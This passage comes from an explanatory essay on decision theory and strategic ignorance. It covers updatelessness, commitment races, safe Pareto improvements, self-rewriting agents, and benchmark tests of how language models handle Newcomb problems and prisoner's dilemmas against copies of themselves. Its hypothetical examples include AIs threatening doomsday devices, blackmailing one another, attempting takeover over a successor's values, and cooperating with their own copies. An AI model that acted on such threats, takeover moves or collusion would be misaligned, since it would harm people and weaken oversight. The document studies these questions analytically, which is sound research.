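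Demski's *eventual learning* condition would prevent this. At each time, the agent applies UDT using the beliefs she held at some earlier time, and that earlier time moves forward without limit. She is still updateless about recent facts but eventually updates on every fact. In the repeated game, she would eventually stop paying. If the predictor tossed a new coin each week, Demski would want her to learn to pay. He doesn't know whether a rich enough prior could make an ordinary UDT agent learn in this way. He offers eventual learning as an illustration, not as a rule of rationality.

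An agent who updates, even if only eventually, may want to alter herself so that she never updates. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would keep her own decision theory either, and that an agent with a broad and foolish prior probably wouldn't. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results on when agents using any of several versions of UDT preserve their properties over time.

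His other reason for revising the prior is that an agent may be unsure which prior is right. Suppose people want an AI to reason from their own prior but can't tell which of two candidates that is, though the AI could find out. If the AI stayed updateless about the question and acted on an even mixture of the two, it might cause what people would consider a catastrophe, so they would want it to update. This goes beyond awareness growth, because the AI knows both candidates from the start. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the originators of open-minded updatelessness wrote that they had also meant it to cover reflection on how to set priors.

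Updating after a delay helps an agent deal with imaginary lizards but not with a patient opponent. Suppose she waits ten weeks before updating on what she learns. A blackmailer loses $10,000 each week he carries out his threat and gains $5,000 each week she pays. If he holds out for ten weeks, he loses $100,000. She then updates on his commitment and starts to pay, and he recovers his losses after another 20 weeks. If he can predict this, he has a reason to commit. Waiting longer before updating increases his losses, but she also keeps paying for longer in games she would do better to leave.

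### Commitments that bind only after a delay

One could give the drivers time to notice that their commitments clash, rather than change how they form their priors. In one proposal, agents publish their commitments on a shared system that records when each one arrived. Each commitment stays tentative for, say, one minute. Before then, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. An agent who published later can make this decision depend on what an agent who published earlier decides.

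Suppose both drivers lose 100 in a crash, and if only one swerves, he loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice publishes a commitment to dare. A second later, before seeing hers, Bob publishes the same commitment. If both commitments were binding immediately, the drivers would crash. Under the proposal, Bob has time to read Alice's commitment, and he submits a decision to withdraw his own unless she withdraws hers. She doesn't, so he swerves. They may also have time to find a better outcome, such as both stopping while Bob pays Alice 1 and publicly declares her the braver driver. She then gets 11 and he loses only 1.

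The delay makes it useful for Bob to learn that their commitments clash. But he is still worse off for publishing second, so both drivers still want to publish before they know enough. Bob would do even better if he could not respond to Alice's commitment and she knew this, because she would then have to withdraw or crash. The proposal therefore forbids some commitments, so it works only if agents can't easily bind themselves in some other way. For example, a driver who throws out her steering wheel before using the system avoids the delay.

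### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would not need to hurry. An agent can take as long as it likes to commit, provided it finishes before it simulates the other side and uses little enough computing power that the other side can still simulate it. Once it has committed, it can look at anything, because it can no longer give in to a threat.

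Both sides would then commit without having seen each other's commitments, so they might still clash. The post suggests punishments that grow with the size of the clash. If two agents are dividing a pie and each commits to taking 49 per cent, both get what they want. If each commits to 51 per cent, each destroys anything above 49 per cent that the other takes, and then another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. The punishments feed on each other until each agent is left with a share s for which

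s = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − s),

which gives s = 47. A small misjudgement therefore wastes only 6 per cent of the pie. Under the same rule, two agents who each demanded 60 per cent would end up with 20 per cent each, and if both demanded more than two thirds, nothing would be left. The extra punishment is there to deter greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70 per cent in the hope of meeting someone timid, and would lose nothing by it if the other side turned out to want 51.

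This solution is itself a form of strategic ignorance, because each agent deliberately avoids finding out what the other has done. It also requires an agent to work out a sensible demand without imagining its opponent accurately enough to discover the opponent's threats. Within days, the post's author was no longer sure this was possible, and gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working.

Three days later the author reported another, possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to anyone who had issued a rigid ultimatum before learning of the exception. This would avoid some fights without seeming to encourage ultimatums, because nobody influenced by the exception could benefit from it. But if agents add such exceptions, an ultimatum succeeds only when the person issuing it doesn't know that it will. The author still argues that graded punishment might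 prevent a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

A commenter argued that refusing an ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to issue it, even if whoever issued it can no longer change anything. If many agents made themselves rigid to win, others would learn to suspect all rigid agents and refuse them. Such refusals could deter people who can at least roughly foresee them, but not an agent like the crazy predictor, who would have issued the ultimatum anyway.

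### Making a clash less costly

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The Center on Long-Term Risk set out a research agenda on such changes in April 2026. The Center favors them partly because the agents don't have to agree on what is fair. The two AIs with different bargaining solutions failed because they disagreed about that.

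In one of the agenda's examples, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. The first demands 50 per cent of the influence over those values. The second demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With a *renegotiation* program, each AI makes the same demand as before. But if they fail to agree, and both have such programs, each tries to take over without using a doomsday device, so the fight is less destructive for both.

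An agent can also give its successor a *surrogate goal*, a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. A blackmailer then does better to threaten the new goal. If the successor is as likely to give in as before, the blackmailer gains as much from threatening, but carrying out the threat no longer harms what the original agent cared about.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study how far such changes can reduce losses from failing to coordinate in games such as Chicken. According to the agenda, they found conditions under which each agent would choose to take part, and under which no agent ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. In Chicken, this would limit a driver's loss to 1 instead of 10.

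However, a smaller loss could make drivers more reckless. If a clash cost Alice only 1, always daring would be worth −p instead of −10p, so it would be better than swerving for every p below 1. An opponent who foresees this may refuse to take part in the arrangement, and then the crash costs 10 again. One remedy, which the agenda calls *participation independence*, is for each agent to make the same demand whether or not the other takes part. A stricter condition is that the agent makes the same demand as it would have if it had known in advance that the other wouldn't take part. An AI would meet the first condition but not the second if it demanded 60 per cent whether or not its opponent took part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known beforehand that the opponent would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary.

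The results also rest on assumptions that the Center wants to relax or understand better. One is that agents choose their commitments independently, which excludes an agent who broadcasts a commitment to influence the others. Agents must also be able to verify how the others would have behaved in different circumstances, and they need suitable beliefs about opponents who refuse to take part. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that use commitments others can verify after the fact. An early AI that hastily binds itself to an unconditional demand may also make a safe Pareto improvement impossible later.

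None of these proposals makes it safe for an agent to learn about its opponent before deciding what to demand. Safe Pareto improvements come closest. If an agent's demand does not depend on whether its opponent will take part in one, the agent can safely find out whether the opponent will, and reading the opponent's program may help both avoid a destructive fight. But an agent that is still choosing its demand can lose by reading that program, because it may find a commitment and yield to it. Promising to withdraw its demand if the two demands are incompatible would not solve this, because an opponent who knew of the promise would demand more.

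The agenda acknowledges that agents may therefore base their demands on coarse facts about each other, such as whether the other uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and avoid using more detailed information. They would then probably make incompatible demands more often, though a good fallback would make each clash less harmful.

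## Whether an AI would come to reason this way

A superintelligent AI might become updateless by examining how it makes decisions and rewriting itself, or because training or competition favored agents that choose by policy. None of these routes is certain to work, although some people dismiss problems such as blackmail between advanced AIs because they assume a superintelligent AI would be updateless. An AI that became only partly updateless would still prefer not to learn some things.

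### What a self-rewriting agent would change

Soares and Fallenstein consider an AI that starts out using CDT and can rewrite its own code. Someone is about to copy it, and it will then play its copy in the game where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If it stays as it is, both defect and it gets 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before the copying, the copy inherits the change and it gets 2. The rewrite causes the copy to cooperate, so CDT recommends rewriting.

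Suppose the AI misses that chance and gets another one after the copying. It now treats its copy's behavior as fixed, so rewriting itself would make only one of the two players cooperate. It declines, and so does the copy. The AI's goals haven't changed, but it no longer counts the copy's cooperation as an effect of the rewrite.

In general, a CDT agent that rewrites itself will adopt the policy with the best causal effects, judged from the moment of the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent would do well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after the rewrite, but badly in those that began before it. If a predictor reads the new code and then fills the transparent boxes, the agent leaves the thousand behind and expects $990,010. If the predictor filled them the day before, using the old code, the agent takes both boxes and expects $11,000.

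This gap matters because other people may keep copies of an AI's original code. In *retro blackmail*, the researcher from the counterfactual blackmail problem has such a copy. Before he decides whether to release his virus, the AI can install a patch that would make it refuse to pay. He knows this and uses the original code to predict whether the AI will install the patch. If he predicts that it will, he leaves the AI alone, and it loses nothing.

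A CDT agent does not install the patch, because it thinks the prediction depends on the researcher's copy, which it cannot influence. Let r be the probability it assigns to the copy's installing the patch. If the copy does, the researcher holds back and the AI's own patch makes no difference. If the copy does not, he releases the virus, and the AI loses $100 million without the patch or $150 million with it. The patch therefore seems to cost it

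$50 million × (1 − r).

An AI that was certain its copy would decline would pay almost $50 million (Soares and Fallenstein use $49 million) to keep the patch out, and would then pay the $100 million ransom as well. It would lose $149 million in total, while an AI that installed the patch would lose nothing.

Offering the patch before the theft doesn't help, because the researcher steals the original version. From the moment it starts running, a CDT agent believes it can't affect that version. The agent's programmers would have to give it a better decision theory before switching it on.

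After rewriting itself, this agent has no reason to avoid learning about old predictions, since it takes both boxes whether or not it looks inside the ones filled yesterday. But an AI that expected blackmail would still pay up to $100 million to be visibly unreachable if the researcher could see whether its inbox was open but couldn't read its new code. It would also pay $49 million to avoid the patch that would have made it safe to read his messages.

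The AI would also want to rewrite itself before learning much else. In counterfactual mugging, suppose the predictor will read the AI's code after the coin toss. If the AI rewrites itself before it sees the coin, it adopts the policy of paying, which has an expected value of $450. If it sees heads first, it adopts the policy of refusing, because it no longer sees a way to gain the $1,000. It therefore does better not to look at the coin until it has rewritten itself.

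Soares and Fallenstein think EDT is unstable in a similar way, but whether an EDT agent can protect itself depends on what it has already seen, not on when the predictor acted. Until it looks inside the boxes, it treats its choice as evidence about their contents, even if the predictor filled them yesterday. It would therefore rewrite itself to leave the thousand behind, and could then look safely. It would pay for a blindfold only if it couldn't rewrite itself before seeing the contents.

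### Which agents would survive competition

Soto gives one argument that competition would favor updateful agents and another that it would favor updateless ones. An updateless agent bets heavily on her prior. If she dares in Chicken because she thinks most opponents will swerve, she gains when she is right and crashes when she is wrong. An updateful agent avoids the crash by responding to what her opponent has done. Soto compares this to gambling, where people who stake a carefully limited part of their money on each favorable bet tend to outlast people who maximize their expected wealth. But updateful agents give in to anyone who commits first, and could lose most of their resources that way.

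The version of Chicken with normal and crazy predictors shows how either could happen. Suppose an agent starts with 100 units and loses 1 whenever she swerves and 10 whenever she crashes. Every predictor dares against an updateful agent, so she swerves every time and lasts 100 games. An updateless agent who is certain that 5 per cent of predictors are crazy always dares. If she is right, she loses half a unit per game on average and lasts about 200 games. If 30 per cent are actually crazy, she loses an average of 3 units per game and lasts about 33.

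In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated competition between agents programmed to follow FDT or CDT. Agents that earned more left more descendants. In one simulation, 3,000 agents, half of each kind, faced the transparent boxes 100 times in each generation. The prizes were 1,000 and 10,000, and the predictor was right 99 per cent of the time. Expected earnings per round were 9,910 for an FDT agent and 1,100 for a CDT agent, so FDT quickly took over. FDT took over within 200 generations even when every agent began as CDT and FDT agents appeared only by mutation. When Topper drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs.

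The advantage was smaller in a prisoner's dilemma between agents who received signals about each other's type. The population began with equal numbers of CDT agents, FDT agents and agents who always cooperated. When the signals were right 90 per cent of the time, the expected payoff per game in the first generation was 6.8 for an FDT agent and 6.1 for a CDT agent. FDT agents cooperated only when the signal identified the other player as another FDT agent. When the signals were right 60 per cent of the time or less, FDT agents never cooperated, and so did no better than CDT agents. They began to take over the population when accuracy reached about 65 per cent.

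These simulations don't test Soto's worry about bad priors, because the agents knew how accurate the predictions and signals were and how common each type was. They also left out impostors, agents that give off the same signals as FDT agents but always defect. If the first generation had included a few, each would average 9.4 against an FDT agent, which would usually cooperate with it, and 7.8 per game overall. An FDT agent gets less than that overall, so evolution might favor agents that only look updateless.

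### What training rewards

Some ordinary training methods push a system towards CDT. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error which behavior brings the most reward, and many such systems estimate the reward from each action. Suppose one of these systems repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. The predictor can tell how often the system takes one box, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. The opaque box is therefore just as likely to be full when the system takes both boxes as when it takes one, and taking both brings $1 more. The system learns to take both boxes, and the predictor responds by leaving the opaque box empty.

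*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* cites a 2021 result about learners of this kind. They can settle only on a policy whose actions look best given that they are following it, and that may not be the best policy available. The infra-Bayesian agent in the paper's own experiment, from May 2026, compares whole policies instead. Each policy is a probability p of taking the opaque box alone. A predictor with accuracy α predicts that choice with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so the policy's expected reward is

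10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

Raising p, the probability of taking one box, from 0 to 1 changes the expected payoff by 10(2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when the predictor's accuracy, α, is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box yields an average of 9 and always taking both yields 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above the 0.55 threshold and both boxes below it.

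The programmers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not have to discover this by trial and error. It also chose without seeing inside the opaque box, so the experiment didn't test whether it would leave money behind after seeing the contents. An EDT agent would have made the same choices. The program handles only single-step problems with a few possible outcomes. It shows that programmers can build a policy selector of this limited kind, but not that training would produce one.

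Another test in the same paper is relevant to the danger of a bad prior. An agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. In a safe world, one pays more often than the other, but in a risky world the better one occasionally makes the player lose 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, a standard Bayesian agent that had expected only 1 per cent to be risky had a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent. The infra-Bayesian agent, which prepared for the worst case instead of assigning a probability to risky worlds, had a rate of 4 per cent. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution typically left it 39.6 units short of the best policy, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior.

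Training can also make a language model more sympathetic to CDT. Researchers showed this in 2026 by training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. The researchers generated 16 responses to each problem and scored each response by its average payoff against the others. If a fraction c of the others cooperated, cooperating scored 2c − 1 and defecting scored 2c. Defecting therefore always scored 1 more than cooperating, although a group that all cooperated would have scored more than one that all defected.

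After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On 130 questions about its attitudes to decision theory, it changed 24 answers from the one EDT favors to the one CDT favors, and only two the other way. The researchers designed the training to produce this effect with few resources, and they don't know how strong the effect would be in the training that companies actually use. They suggest that developers could perhaps override it by training a model to reason the way they want.

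### What language models say and do

The 130 questions come from DTBench, a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in December 2024. According to Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test understanding, for example by asking what EDT or CDT would recommend in some situation. They have correct answers, and random guessing would get 40 per cent of them right. The other 130 are attitude questions, which ask what the model itself favors and have no correct answers. Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with a better understanding of decision theory were also more likely to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

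The best models now understand this material almost perfectly. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the 407 questions correctly. More capable models still tend to favor EDT over CDT. Cooper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between understanding and this preference among Anthropic's models, but only 0.55 among OpenAI's. They don't know why. Better understanding of a particular scenario doesn't fully explain the preference, because a model's general ability still predicted its attitude after they controlled for that understanding.

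The attitude questions are weak evidence that these models are becoming updateless, because EDT and FDT recommend the same answer to nearly all of them. The two theories give different answers in only a few cases, such as the ride out of the desert and counterfactual mugging. The benchmark's creators are considering adding more questions of this kind. When researchers asked directly which decision theory was correct, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 of their answers.

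A model's choices may not match what it endorses. In a separate test, Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem by default, and took one only when told to disregard what most philosophers think. In an informal test in early 2026, seven leading models all said they would take one box. The tester then reduced the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. An EDT or FDT agent would now take both boxes unless the predictor was right more than about 99.95 per cent of the time, but only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched. Grok 4 calculated that one box was worth about $990 and both about $1,010, but still took one.

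Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested choices more systematically. They had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. They collected ten responses at each level. When the models were told nothing about similarity, all except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

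| Model | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | always defect at 0%, and always cooperate from somewhere between 60% and 80% upwards |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperates most, 70% of the time, at a score of 80%, and falls back to never cooperating at higher scores |
| GPT 5.4 mini | always defects, even at 100% |
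| GPT-4o | mixes both actions at every score |

The models' written reasoning suggests that those who cooperated did so mostly for selfish reasons. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as them, and usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. In the copying example, a lone cooperator gets nothing. With those payoffs, cooperating at a score of s is worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better above 50 per cent. If a model assumed instead that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice, the threshold would be 75 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, as CDT recommends.

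Some of the cooperation had a weaker basis. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the score described how different the players were instead of how similar.

Training Kimi K2.6 to defect against its copies also made it endorse CDT more often, so its choices and stated views seem to be connected. GPT 5.4 mini's choices also fit the reasoning it gave for them. But Fable's answer changed with the wording of the question, so a model's stated decision theory is weak evidence of what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. The prisoner's dilemma also can't show whether a model would choose ignorance, because the players have no opportunity to decline to learn a fact.

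The differences between models fit a doubt Soto expressed in 2024. He thought it unlikely (below 50 per cent) that most superintelligences would converge on one precise, high level of updatelessness and could then easily cooperate. "Level" is a simplification, because an agent can be updateless about coin tosses, for example, but not about digits of pi.

Soto's reason is that the value of most commitments depends on how other agents think. An AI that knew only as much game theory as people do now would recognize a few commitments as clearly good and a few as clearly bad, but would be unsure about most. Learning more might not resolve its uncertainty, because the other AIs would also be learning and becoming harder to predict. AIs that started with different beliefs, or thought about the questions in a different order, could therefore end up updateless about different things.

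### Whether such an AI would seek knowledge

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs with very different goals would tend to use some of the same means to achieve them, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the argument. An agent with almost any goal has reason to become better at thinking and to learn about the world, because both help it achieve that goal. Knowledge would then be an *instrumental goal*, which an agent wants for the sake of something else. Good's theorem supports this claim for an agent whom nobody else is watching or predicting. Strategic ignorance is an exception, but usually a narrow one, even for an updateful AI.

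Suppose an AI runs a shipping company. By learning about port delays, fuel prices and engine wear, it can save $5 million a year, and nobody treats it worse for knowing these things. It also has to buy a ship, and the company's owners have written a note stating the most they are willing to pay. If the seller knows the AI has read the note, he will hold out for more, and the AI expects to pay $2 million extra. Reading the note would also be worth $300,000, because it would keep the AI from paying more than the ship is worth to the owners.

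An updateful AI learns everything except what is in the note, so it gives up $300,000 but keeps the $5 million. An updateless AI can read the note too. Its policy is never to pay more than it would have paid without the note, and to walk away sooner if the note gives a lower price. If the seller can recognize this policy, he gains nothing by holding out, and the AI gets the $300,000 as well as keeping the $5 million. If the seller can see that the AI has read the note but can't recognize its policy, an updateless AI should also leave the note unread.

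An updateful AI could get the same benefit from an enforceable limit on what it may pay. It could also get it by rewriting itself before the negotiation, if the seller could inspect the new code. An EDT agent can safely read the shipping forecast even if it would refuse to look into the transparent boxes.

But if an AI gathers as much knowledge as it can and only later decides to become updateless, it may be too late for some of what it has learned, because its prior will already include those facts, as with the AI that saw the coin land heads before it rewrote itself. A language model is in a similar position. It learns a great deal from its training text before it makes any decisions, so its developers can't easily give it a policy chosen in ignorance of that text. They may not need to, because a predictor would use few of the facts in it against the model. Soto observes that people have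 also learned a great deal about the world, and so far they don't seem to have lost any important strategic advantage by it.
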